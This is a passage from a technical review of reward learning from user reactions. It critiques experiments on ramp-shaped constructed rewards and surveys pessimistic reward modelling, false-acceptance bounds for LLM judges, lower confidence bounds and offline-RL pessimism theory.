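Reaching 90% accuracy without any labels is a strong result. The algorithm that kept learning scored 14 to 17 percentage points higher than the other, far more than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues credit inverse-gap weighting, which they say better balances experimenting with using what the system knows. The amount of data probably matters too. The first algorithm chose its policy from 5,000 random guesses, of which only about 500 would have been right, while the second went on learning from another 55,000 guesses, which were right increasingly often.

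The evidence for the ramp is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues say it beats the step by a clear margin, but the difference in accuracy is 0.9 points for the better algorithm and 3.3 points for the other. Assuming independent runs, the standard errors of those differences are about 2.7 and 2.6 points, respectively. The ramp's strongest result is in the better algorithm's average reward, where its advantage is about two standard errors, but four runs are too few to settle whether that advantage is real.

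The digit task was also unlikely to expose the step's weakness, which is that small errors matter when the true posterior lies close to the threshold. Exactly one guess in ten is right, so the true posterior is 1 for the right guess after a success and 0.11 for a wrong guess after a failure. The thresholds tried for the step lay between 0.33 and 0.65, far from both. A task in which several answers succeed some of the time would have been a harder test for the step. (Choosing the best threshold by accuracy would also take labels, which a real system doesn't have.)

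### The test on text

For the text test, Zhang and colleagues used only the algorithm that keeps learning, with the ramp. The assistant answered 10,000 of the Chatbot Arena questions at random to train the guesser, then learned its policy on the other 10,000. The guesser and the reward model were separately tuned copies of Llama 3 8B, a small language model. Training took only about nine hours on a single graphics processor.

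Over the second 10,000 questions, the assistant learned to favour the good answers, and the average constructed reward stayed below the average true reward. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the text experiment matched their theory, but the prompts and settings in their paper make the result less informative than it looks.

The language model that played the user could see the answer as well as its instructions, so a dissatisfied reaction could say what was wrong with the answer, as in "an 8 is too small". Such a reaction breaks the assumption that feedback depends only on the question and the reward. This is dangerous because a complaint that names the fault identifies the wrong answer, so that answer's posterior can rise from 0.25 towards 1, and the ramp would then reward a failure. Neither the assumption nor the instructions prevented this, and an average over all conversations can't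 show how often it happened.

The reward model's prompt contained the question, an answer, and a request to judge whether the answer was good. Llama 3 8B had learned a good deal about answer quality before it received any feedback. The bad answers came from a far smaller model than the good ones, so the difference was probably easy to see. To find out how much the assistant learned from the reactions, we would need to compare it with the same model trained without them. Zhang and colleagues reported neither that comparison nor one with a model trained on the true rewards. They reported repeated runs for the digits but not for this test.

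### A setting on the edge of the theory

The proof requires $\alpha$ to be below $K/2$ and $\theta$ to be above $\alpha/(K-\alpha)$. For the text test, Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = 5/2$ and $\theta = 1$. With five answers, $K/2$ is also $5/2$ and $\alpha/(K-\alpha)$ is also 1, so both conditions just fail. The formula for the width of the ramp then gives

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2.5} - \frac{1}{5-2.5}\right) = 0$$

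but they used $\sigma = 0.1$.

This doesn't invalidate the experiment, because the data satisfy much tighter limits. Each question has exactly one good answer, so $\alpha = 1$ and $\theta = 1$ are valid and give $\sigma = 0.375$. If reactions carry information only about success, a wrong answer's true posterior after a complaint is 0.25. The experiment's ramp starts at 0.3, so it still gives every failure 0 when the guesser is exact, but it leaves far less room for error.

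| | Limits that fit the data | Setting used |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp starts at | 0.625 | 0.3 |
| Ramp reaches 1 at | 1 | 0.4 |
| Overestimate at which a failure starts to earn reward | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| Overestimate at which a failure earns the full reward | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Underestimate at which a success starts to lose reward | 0 | 0.6 |

If the guesser puts a wrong answer at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the chosen setting gives it a reward of 0.5, while the tighter limits give it 0. The chosen setting also gives a good answer its full reward even if the guesser puts it at 0.4 instead of 1. This may well have helped the assistant learn, but the setting removed most of the protection against overestimates.

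### Why the two curves differ

In the text test, the theory predicts no gap between the constructed and true rewards if the guesser is exact. The good answer always succeeds and the bad ones never do, so both rewards are 1 for the good answer and 0 for every bad one, and their curves would coincide.

The gap must come from errors in learning. After a satisfied reaction, the good answer's posterior should be 1, and the ramp reduces its reward only if the guesser's estimate falls below 0.4. The guesser must therefore have made some very large underestimates to produce the lower curve. The same argument applies to the digits, where one guess is always right and the other nine are always wrong. In both tests the guesser's net error was in the safe direction, but the proof doesn't guarantee this for an inexact guesser.

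An average below the truth also doesn't mean that every constructed reward was. Suppose the assistant sends 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. The right answers get 0.9 on average, a total of 720, and 40 of the wrong ones get a full reward of 1. The average constructed reward is

$$\frac{720 + 40}{1{,}000} = 0.76$$

which is below the true average of 0.80, although the system accepted one failure in five. As the assistant improves, it sends fewer wrong answers, so these errors fade from the average even if the guesser is no better at recognising them. Finding them takes an audit of single cases.

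Zhang and colleagues plot running averages over all rounds since the random phase, which smooths the results further. A late change in either reward would barely move the curve.

All the reactions in these tests followed a rule or an instruction. Maghakian and colleagues had tried the earlier step method on data from a working recommendation system, where indifferent users were a problem. The ramp has not been tested with such users.

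### Conversations of several turns

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues extended the method to conversations in which the assistant may need to ask questions before it can answer, and the user reacts only at the end. The shop's assistant, for example, may need to ask "men's or women's?" first. It has to learn both which endings are good and which questions lead to them.

In this method, a conversation is a series of *states*, each being the point the conversation has reached. The assistant's action moves the conversation to a new state, and its action in the final state earns a true reward of 0 or 1. The feedback may depend on the context, the final state and the reward, but not on the earlier turns or the final action.

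The guesser needs random final answers from each final state, and some of those states are hard to reach, so the method starts with an extra stage.

1. For each final state, learn a policy that reaches it as often as possible. The system can do this without feedback, because it can see where a conversation ends up.
2. Drop the states that even these policies rarely reach.
3. For each remaining state, use its policy to get there, give a random final answer, and record the reaction. Train a separate guesser on the results.
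4. Learn how to act over the whole conversation, using the constructed reward at the end.

Step 2 uses a cut-off, $\varepsilon$. The system drops a state if the policy trained to reach it does so in less than a fraction $4\varepsilon$ of conversations. With high probability, no policy reaches a dropped state in more than a fraction $6\varepsilon$ of conversations, so ignoring it does little harm. The remaining states can still require many conversations to study. If the system reaches a state in 3% of conversations, collecting 5,000 reactions there takes about 167,000 conversations.

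The designer must supply the fixed reward $c$ for final states in which all actions are equally good. The theory uses the same $c$ for all such states, so it can't cover a shop where some of them are dead ends and others are so easy that every answer works.

The regret bound grows as $T^{3/4}$, which is worse than for single answers. Leaving out everything except $T$, $\varepsilon$ and the number of reactions per state, $N_0$, the main costs are

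$$\underbrace{\frac{N_0}{\varepsilon}}_{\text{collecting reactions}} + \underbrace{T\varepsilon}_{\text{ignoring rare states}} + \underbrace{\frac{T}{\sqrt{N_0}}}_{\text{errors in the guesser}}$$

If $N_0 = \sqrt{T}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/4}$, each of the three terms in the total loss is $T^{3/4}$. Halving the average loss then takes sixteen times as many conversations, instead of eight. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better method could achieve this with fewer.

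### Results over several turns

The first test was an artificial problem with three turns and five actions. In a good state, one action keeps the conversation in a good state 90% of the time, and each of the others does so 10% of the time. A bad state always leads to another bad state, and the conversation then ends with a reward of 0. In the last good state, the right action succeeds 90% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best possible average reward is therefore $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and acting at random gives about 0.018.

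The feedback was a single bit, which equalled the reward in 70% of conversations and was reversed in the other 30%. The context showed which rule applied. The average true reward approached 0.7 during 40,000 conversations of policy learning. The plot leaves out more than 21,000 earlier conversations, in which the system learned to reach the two final states and collected reactions there.

This is the most informative test of the lower bound, because the ideal constructed reward is below the true one here. A wrong action in the last good state succeeds 10% of the time, but its posterior after a success is only $0.1/1.3 = 0.077$, so the ramp gives it 0. As the theory predicts, Zhang and colleagues observed a small gap that closed as the assistant stopped choosing wrong actions. But the guesser had very little to learn, since there were only one bit of feedback and two possible contexts.

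The second test used about 3,700 requests to book restaurants or cinema tickets. The assistant first chose from three clarifying questions, only one of which was useful. It then chose from five bookings, only one of which was correct. A language model wrote the useless questions, the wrong bookings and the user's reactions, following instructions to make the user satisfied or not. The average true reward rose to 0.95, compared with 1 for a perfect assistant.

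The random phase took 500 requests, compared with 10,000 in the earlier text test. If a guesser built on a pretrained language model can generally learn from so few requests, random answering is a much smaller obstacle for a real shop than the regret bounds suggest.

The $T^{3/4}$ guarantee doesn't cover this result. Learning a separate policy to reach each state would be infeasible in a dialogue, where the state is the whole conversation so far, so Zhang and colleagues instead chose questions and bookings at random for the first 500 requests. They then trained the assistant with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely. Their theory also assumes that the context doesn't affect how a conversation moves from state to state, but a customer's reply to a clarifying question depends on what the customer wants.

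The bookings may also have been easy to tell apart without feedback. Each wrong booking differed from the correct one in a detail such as the city, date or number of people, and the assistant could check many of these details against the request. As in the earlier text test, Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the same language model picked the right booking before training, so it is unknown how much of the 0.95 came from the reactions.

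## Adding a margin for uncertainty

Most systems that learn from text train a reward model on a feedback model's labels, as Peng and colleagues did, rather than using the action posterior. This process doesn't keep the estimate below the true reward, so the designer has to subtract a margin. The margin has to allow for failures that the feedback model labels as approval, and for limited data.

### A bound from the false-acceptance rate

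Suppose the shop's assistant has sent one answer many times, and the feedback model reads a share $m$ of the reactions as approval. Let $f$ be the answer's true success rate. Let $q$ be the share of its successes that the feedback model reads as approval, and $p$ the share of its failures, which is the false-acceptance rate. Approvals come from both, so

$$m = q f + p\,(1-f)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same identity for language models that grade other models' answers. We don't need to know $q$ to get a bound. It can't be more than 1, so $m \le f + p(1-f)$, and rearranging gives

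$$f \ge \frac{m-p}{1-p}$$

If the feedback model classifies half of the reactions as approval, the true success rate is at least 0.48 when $p = 0.03$ and at least 0.29 when $p = 0.30$. The bound falls as $p$ rises, so a designer who knows only an upper limit on $p$ can use that limit and still have a valid bound. The bound applies to the answer's average reward, not to any single conversation.

The correction matters most for bad answers. With $p = 0.30$, an answer that always fails still appears to succeed 30% of the time, and the bound lowers this apparent success rate to 0.

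Statisticians often solve the identity for $f$ itself, which gives $(m-p)/(q-p)$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for results graded by a language model. If a strict feedback model recognises only 60% of successes, then $m = 0.5$ and $p = 0.03$ imply a success rate of 0.82, far above the bound of 0.48. But the estimate requires a measurement of $q$ and can be too high or too low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it is also unstable when $q$ and $p$ are close. With $q = 0.35$ and $p = 0.30$, an error of 0.01 in $m$ changes the estimate by 0.2 but the bound by only 0.014.

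### Counting the right conversations

The share $m$ must be computed over all conversations in which the assistant sent the answer, including those where the shopper gave no clear verdict. In the earlier case where satisfied shoppers were more talkative, using only the clear verdicts would give a "lower bound" of 0.8 on a true rate of 0.5, even with a perfect feedback model. Using all conversations gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is low but valid. The rate $p$ must likewise be computed over all failures.

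It also has to hold for the kind of answer in question. Kongsilp's second reader had false-acceptance rates between 0.5% and 8.1% on different kinds of task, and the rate for charming wrong answers could be far higher. Suppose shoppers approve of a charming answer 60% of the time and a plain one 50%, and the feedback model accepts half of the charming failures but 3% of the plain ones.

| | Approval | Bound with $p = 0.03$ for both | Bound with each answer's own $p$ |
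|---|---|---|---|
| Charming answer | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Plain answer | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Using a single $p$ for all answers never changes their order, because the bound always rises with $m$. Here it also gives the charming answer a false guarantee. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the term "judge invariance" for the assumption that error rates measured on one model's answers also hold for another's. A shop makes this assumption whenever it retrains its assistant and keeps the old $p$.

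Both shares come from samples, so each needs its own allowance for chance. If $m = 0.5$ comes from 100 conversations, its standard error is 0.05 and its lower 95% limit is about 0.42. The sample of known failures is often small as well. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, and it wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in a test set. That is 3.2%, but the true rate could be as high as 8% at the same level of confidence. A shop with those figures should calculate

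$$\frac{0.42 - 0.08}{1 - 0.08} = 0.37$$

instead of 0.48. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with a probability of at least 90%.

That paper repeated the correction 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates, and took the middle 95% of the results. This method understates the uncertainty when the test set contains no false acceptances, because every resampled rate is then 0, although no false acceptances in 94 failures is still compatible with a true rate of 3%.

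### Lower confidence bounds

A reward model also scores answers that have drawn few reactions or none, so some of its estimates are much less certain than others. A *lower confidence bound* subtracts a multiple of the standard error, $s$, from the estimate:

$$\hat r_{\text{low}} = \hat r - z\,s$$

If the errors are normally distributed, $z = 1$ gives a value below the truth 84% of the time, and $z = 1.645$ does so 95% of the time.

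Suppose the reward model scores a familiar answer at 0.70 ± 0.05 and a new one at 0.80 ± 0.20, where ± gives the standard error. If these scores were simple averages of yes-or-no verdicts, the errors would correspond to 84 verdicts on the familiar answer and about 4 on the new one. An assistant that compares only the scores sends the new answer. If it first subtracts one standard error from each, the familiar answer gets 0.65 and the new one 0.60, so it sends the familiar one.

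If both standard errors were 0.05, the scores would be 0.65 and 0.75, and the assistant would still choose the new answer, because equal margins don't change which score is higher. A margin protects against overestimates only to the extent that it is larger for worse estimates.

The stated confidence also applies only to an answer chosen in advance. In the earlier example of 100 answers, all truly worth 0.5 and all with a standard error of 0.1, the highest estimate was about 0.75. Subtracting the usual 95% margin leaves

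$$0.75 - 1.645 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

which is still too high, because the assistant has picked the answer with the luckiest error. For all 100 bounds to hold together with 95% probability, each can be allowed to fail only 0.05% of the time. That requires $z = 3.29$, twice the usual margin, and brings the highest score down to 0.42.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies this idea to reward models trained on preference pairs. The usual training method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. The paper's *pessimistic* version keeps every reward function that fits the choices almost as well, and judges each policy by the one that gives it the lowest expected reward.

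They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the question and answer. The least favourable value then has a simple form, which for a single answer is

$$\hat r_{\text{low}}(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - c\,\sqrt{\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features, $c$ sets the level of confidence, and $\Sigma$ adds up how much the compared answers differed in each feature. The margin is large for an answer whose features rarely varied in the data.

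Zhu and colleagues proved that if the data cover the best policy well enough, then with probability $1-\delta$ a policy chosen this way falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. Without the margin, the average shortfall in some cases is at least 0.1 however many comparisons the designer collects.

A later paper by the same three researchers, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), uses an example with three answers to show how this can happen. The first is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. People choose noisily, so there is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours the third answer. If it does, maximum likelihood puts the third answer infinitely far above the first, because a larger gap always makes that result more likely.

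This case also shows a limit of the remedy. Subtracting a finite margin from an infinite estimate achieves nothing, so the guarantee requires a cap on the size of the rewards. In a simulation without a cap, the pessimistic version still ended up choosing bad answers. (It was a single run with 60 comparisons.)

The margin is hard to calculate for large neural networks. The formula above works because the features are fixed and only their weights are uncertain. A neural network also learns its features, and very different settings of its billions of parameters can fit the same data equally well but score new answers differently. No simple formula gives the range of those scores, and Zhu and colleagues call exact intervals for such models "hard and costly" to estimate. Their 2024 alternative gradually replaces each label with the model's own prediction, so that a result seen only once has little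 influence. This penalises rare answers without calculating an interval, so it doesn't provide a confidence level.

Researchers use two main approximations. One is to freeze the network and treat only its last layer as uncertain. The formula then applies again, but it ignores errors in the frozen features. The other is to train several reward models and use their disagreement as the standard error, which misses errors the models share.

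### Below what?

Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so a designer can't place them below the true reward until a zero is set. It has to be set for each question, because the zero level is "arbitrary for each prompt" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Without that zero, a score of 0.65 after subtracting a margin doesn't mean that the answer succeeds at least 65% of the time, or even that it is better than a failure.

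Zhu and colleagues' 2023 proof fixes the zero by requiring the feature weights to add up to zero, which makes the solution unique but doesn't connect the zero with success. It is more useful to measure rewards from a reference policy, usually the model before training. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the reference a reward of zero and calculates the uncertainty of the difference between an answer and the reference. The lower bound then means that, with high probability, the answer is at least that much better than what the original model would have sent, though it may still be a failure if the original model always failed.

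Even the difference between two answers' scores is reliable only if comparisons connect the answers, directly or through other answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this point about data in which people compare poems only with other poems. A team whose annotators compare only answers to the same question can't use the scores to find questions on which every answer fails.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, recover the reward's absolute level by adding coarse labels on single answers, such as good, normal or bad. Their reward model gives each answer a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, but comparisons alone don't determine the zero or unit of the scale. The labels show how often an answer exceeds a low threshold and a high one, which gives two equations for $r$ and $s$. For example, if an answer exceeds a low threshold of 0 in 84%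 of judgements and a high threshold of 1 in 50%, then $r = 1$ and $s = 1$.

These labels fix the true zero only if the thresholds correspond to real success. In Fang and colleagues' tests they didn't. Other models scored the answers, and the thresholds came from the distribution of those scores, so a "good" answer was good compared with the rest of the dataset. Their $s$ also measures how much people disagree. More data doesn't reduce that disagreement, so subtracting $s$ would not give a confidence bound.

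Text has an advantage here because a verdict of approval or failure applies to a single answer and has a natural 0 and 1. If a reward model predicts the probability of approval, a designer can take the lower confidence bound on that probability and then apply the false-acceptance formula. In the example above, the formula lowers the familiar answer's 0.65 to 0.64 when $p = 0.03$ and to 0.50 when $p = 0.30$.

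### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A designer can search for answers that the reward model overrates and lower their scores, instead of calculating a margin for each answer. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET). PET starts with an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons and repeats three steps.

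1. For each question, generate 64 answers and pick the one with the highest score.
2. Lower that answer's score relative to the score of an answer from a reference policy.
3. Keep the scores consistent with the human comparisons.

In symbols, PET looks for the reward function $r$ that minimises

$$V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + w\,L(r)$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is a policy's average score under $r$, $\pi_r$ is the policy that picks the highest-scoring answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons. The weight $w$ prevents the scores from falling without limit. If the comparisons strongly support a high score, lowering it would raise $L(r)$ too much, so the score stays high. If they say little about an answer, its score can fall.

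Xu, Kang and colleagues proved that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy of the same best-of-$n$ type that the data cover, with a gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. They assume that the true reward is among the candidate functions. Their result bounds how much the policy can lose, but doesn't guarantee that any particular score is below the true reward.

PET was tested on summaries of online posts, using language models with a billion parameters. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. When the system picked the best of 64 summaries, its win rate was 32.0% using the ordinary reward model and 39.2% using PET's.

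The larger difference appeared in reinforcement learning. Designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original policy, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers. The table gives the win rates with and without this penalty.

| Reward model | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led the policy to write very poor summaries, while PET's did not. PET could therefore replace the usual safeguard on this task, but its best result was only 0.6 points above the best result without PET. PET had a clearer advantage in a second test, in which the model completed film reviews and the true reward was known to be the probability that the text was positive. It reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the best of the other methods.

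### Picking the best of many answers

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate a margin for each answer. They use it in *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the system sends the one with the highest score. Their version instead sends the answer with the highest lower confidence bound.

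They estimate how reliable each annotator is from details such as age and experience with language models. This estimate adds uncertainty, so the margins are wider than if all annotators were treated as equally reliable. They prove that the average shortfall from the best of the $N$ answers shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For this result, the data need to cover only the kinds of answer that are best, not every possible answer.

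The confidence level is exact only in the limit of infinite data. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true reward 95% of the time did so 92% to 94% of the time with 200 or 400 comparisons, and about 95% with 600. The simulations used three reward features, so this accuracy may not carry over to the real application, which used 2,048 features from a frozen language model and about 34,000 training comparisons.

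For the real test, they trained on PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They chose from up to 128 answers to each of 805 questions. A separate reward model served as the true reward.

| Answers to choose from | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

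The lower bound did better at every size, by 2 to 6 points. It was also added to three other selection rules, and across all four rules it did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The improvement is consistent but small compared with the drop of about 50 points that the same table shows for both methods when the number of answers rose from 40 to 128. If overestimated answers caused that drop, the margin prevented very little of it.

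PRISM's participants rated each answer separately, and Liu, Lu and Sun converted the ratings into 42,306 comparisons. This discarded the level of each rating, which could have served as a reference point.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate before picking the best of $N$ answers, and tests the idea on mathematics and reasoning problems. The designer chooses the multiple freely, so the result has no stated level of confidence.

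### The variance formula

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, proposed a rule for setting the size of the margin. They start from the penalty for leaving the original policy, whose weight is $\beta$ (here unrelated to the start of the ramp). Instead of one score, the reward model gives each answer a probability distribution of possible rewards. An imaginary opponent may replace that distribution with a worse one, but pays a cost of $\beta$ times the divergence between the two. The answer's reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

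$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this simplifies to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Several older rules for combining a group of reward models are special cases of this formula. It gives the average of the group's scores when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. Another rule subtracts a freely chosen multiple of the variance, which is what the formula does for normally distributed scores if $\beta$ is no longer tied to the penalty.

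The formula is cautious because it never gives more than the mean, but it doesn't give a lower bound at a stated confidence. The margin is $\sigma/(2\beta)$ standard deviations, so it varies from answer to answer and depends on the penalty weight $\beta$, which designers choose for other reasons. The table applies the formula to the familiar answer (0.70 ± 0.05) and the new one (0.80 ± 0.20). The percentages are the probabilities that the true reward is at least the score.

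| Rule | Familiar answer | New answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.65 (84%) | 0.60 (84%) | Familiar |
| Variance formula, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.69 (60%) | 0.60 (84%) | Familiar |
| Variance formula, $\beta = 1$ | 0.70 (51%) | 0.78 (54%) | New |

With $\beta = 1$, the "pessimistic" score of the new answer is almost as likely to be above the true score as below it. Hahami and colleagues note that the penalty weight and the degree of caution have different purposes and need not be equal, but they set them equal for simplicity.

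The simplified formula can also be too low. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the full formula gives 0.16, while the simplified one gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simplified version for small groups, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few models. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five models, so the margin could easily be twice what it should be, or a fraction of it.

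### Errors that no margin covers

PET and Liu, Lu and Sun's method were tested on preference data, not on free-text reactions from real users. The variance formula is a theoretical result. A designer who applies any of these methods to labels from a feedback model is assuming that the mathematics also holds for those labels.

They also cover only the estimation gap. Suppose 90% of shoppers thank the assistant for an outdated stock figure, and the shop has 10,000 such conversations. The standard error is 0.003, so the lower 95% confidence bound on approval is 0.895, while the true reward is 0. Training several reward models doesn't reveal the error, because they are all trained on the same thanks and give similar scores.

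The false-acceptance bound can cover this error, but only if the shop measures $p$ from true outcomes, such as completed orders, for that kind of answer. This gives a $p$ of 0.9, and the bound falls to 0. If the shop instead measures $p$ by checking whether the feedback model understood the shoppers' words, it will find almost no mistakes and keep a bound close to 0.9.

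## What a lower bound gives the optimiser

If the constructed reward never exceeds the true one, it doesn't overestimate any policy, but the optimiser can still choose a bad policy if the constructed reward is too low for the good ones. The closer the constructed reward is to the true one for at least one good policy, the less the optimiser can lose.

### A three-line proof

Write $V(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ for its average constructed reward. Suppose that $\hat V(\pi) \le V(\pi)$ for every policy, and that the two are equal for the best policy, $\pi^*$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average constructed reward. Then

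$$\begin{aligned} V(\hat\pi) &\ge \hat V(\hat\pi) && \text{(the constructed value is never too high)} \\ &\ge \hat V(\pi^*) && \text{(}\hat\pi\text{ has the highest constructed value)} \\ &= V(\pi^*) && \text{(the bound is tight for the best policy)} \end{aligned}$$

No policy is better than $\pi^*$ under the true reward, so $\hat\pi$ must be just as good. Zhang and colleagues drew this conclusion for their step reward in 2024.

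The proof needs only averages. A constructed reward may be too high in some conversations, as long as no policy's average is too high.

The same two properties limit regret. For a given question, let $a^*$ be the best answer, $a$ the answer that the assistant sends, and $\underline{f}$ the average constructed reward. The constructed reward equals the true one for $a^*$ and is no higher than the true one for $a$, so

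$$f^*(x,a^*) - f^*(x,a) \le \underline{f}(x,a^*) - \underline{f}(x,a)$$

In the earlier example with averages of 0.8 and 0.3, sending the second answer instead of the first lowers the true reward by 0.5 and the constructed reward by 0.8. Regret in constructed reward is an upper limit on true regret, so an assistant that reduces its constructed regret also lowers that limit. Zhang and colleagues' proof for the algorithm that keeps learning starts from this inequality.

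### When the bound is not tight

Most lower bounds are not exactly tight for the best policy. The *slack* of a bound on a policy is the amount by which it undervalues that policy, $V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi)$. For any rival policy $\pi'$,

$$V(\pi') - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi') - \hat V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi') - \hat V(\pi')$$

The first step holds because $\hat V$ is a lower bound, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest constructed value. The true value of $\hat\pi$ can therefore fall short of another policy's by at most the slack in the lower bound for that other policy.

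Suppose the best policy is worth 0.90 but its constructed value is 0.70. The chosen policy is then worth at least 0.70, so it loses at most 0.20. If the second-best policy is worth 0.85 and its constructed value is 0.82, the chosen policy must be worth at least 0.82, so it loses at most 0.08. The loss is small as long as the bound is close for one good policy, however badly it undervalues the others. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves this result for systems that learn from a fixed set of data.

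They also proved a version for constructed rewards that can be too high, in which the limit on the loss grows by the largest overestimate of *any* policy. A single large overestimate can therefore lead the optimiser to choose a bad policy, while an underestimate does harm only if it affects all the good policies.

Their example has 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has been tried 10,000 times. Each of the others succeeds 1% of the time and has been tried once. At least one of the others almost certainly succeeded on its only trial and so has a perfect record, while the good action almost certainly failed at least once. A system that picks the action with the highest observed success rate will therefore pick a bad one almost every time.

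A standard margin that holds for all 1,000 actions at once with 95% probability is $\sqrt{\log(1000/0.05)/(2n)}$ after $n$ trials. This is 0.02 for the good action and 2.2 for each of the others. Subtracting the margin gives the good action a score of about 0.97 and a bad action with a perfect record a score of about −1.2, so the system picks the good action.

These proofs assume that the optimiser finds the policy with the highest constructed value. If it stops at a policy that scores 0.05 less, the limit on the loss rises by 0.05. This optimisation error can matter more than pessimism when there are many possible actions. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) compared four kinds of pessimistic objective with a simpler one, and none of the four did better at any strength of pessimism.

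### What the data must cover

*Offline reinforcement learning* learns from a fixed log, without trying new actions. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) applied a lower bound to the case where each decision affects the next. Their method works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates the value of every action, including what is likely to follow, and subtracts a margin that covers the possible error.

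If the margin is $\Gamma$, the estimate may already be too low by $\Gamma$ before the method subtracts another $\Gamma$. The slack is therefore up to $2\Gamma$ per step. Suppose the best policy asks "men's or women's?" and then recommends a shoe, with margins of 0.05 and 0.10 for those two actions. The learned policy loses at most

$$2 \times (0.05 + 0.10) = 0.30$$

The margins for all other questions and recommendations do not affect this limit, as long as they are valid. The log therefore needs to cover only one good policy well. A method that uses its estimates without a margin needs a log that covers every policy, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains.

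Pessimism is still not the best rule for every log. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares three rules for choosing one action from a fixed log: take the action with the highest lower bound, the highest average or the highest upper bound. In the worst case, all three are about equally good, because an adversary can always make the result depend on the least-tried action. The paper also proves that any rule that does as well as possible in one situation does much worse than the best possible in another.

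A pessimistic rule does badly when the log covers only bad actions, because it picks the best of those over untried good ones. An optimistic rule does well in that case, but it has the advantage only when the log covers all the bad actions and none of the good ones, which is rare when there are many actions. If two of five actions, chosen at random, have plenty of data, the pessimistic rule has the better guarantee in at least 90% of cases.

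Pessimism usually works better on a shop's log than on a random one, because the shop's current assistant already sends good answers more often than bad ones.

### A floor and a correct choice

A lower bound can offer two separate benefits: a *floor*, which is a number the chosen policy's average true reward is guaranteed to reach, and a correct choice, meaning that no available policy is better. The table shows five constructed rewards for three answers whose average true rewards are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.

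| Constructed reward | Values for the three answers | Guaranteed floor for the chosen answer | Does it pick the best answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Only by luck |
| True reward plus 0.5 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.5 | None | Yes |
| True reward minus 0.2 | 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Tight for the best answer only | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Too low for the best answer | 0.2, 0.3, 0 | 0.3 | No |

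A constant reward of 0 is a valid lower bound, but it scores every answer the same, so the optimiser can't rank them. Its slack on the best answer is 0.8, so the guarantee allows the assistant to lose all of that answer's true reward. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same constant from every estimate doesn't help, because the slack on every policy rises by that constant.

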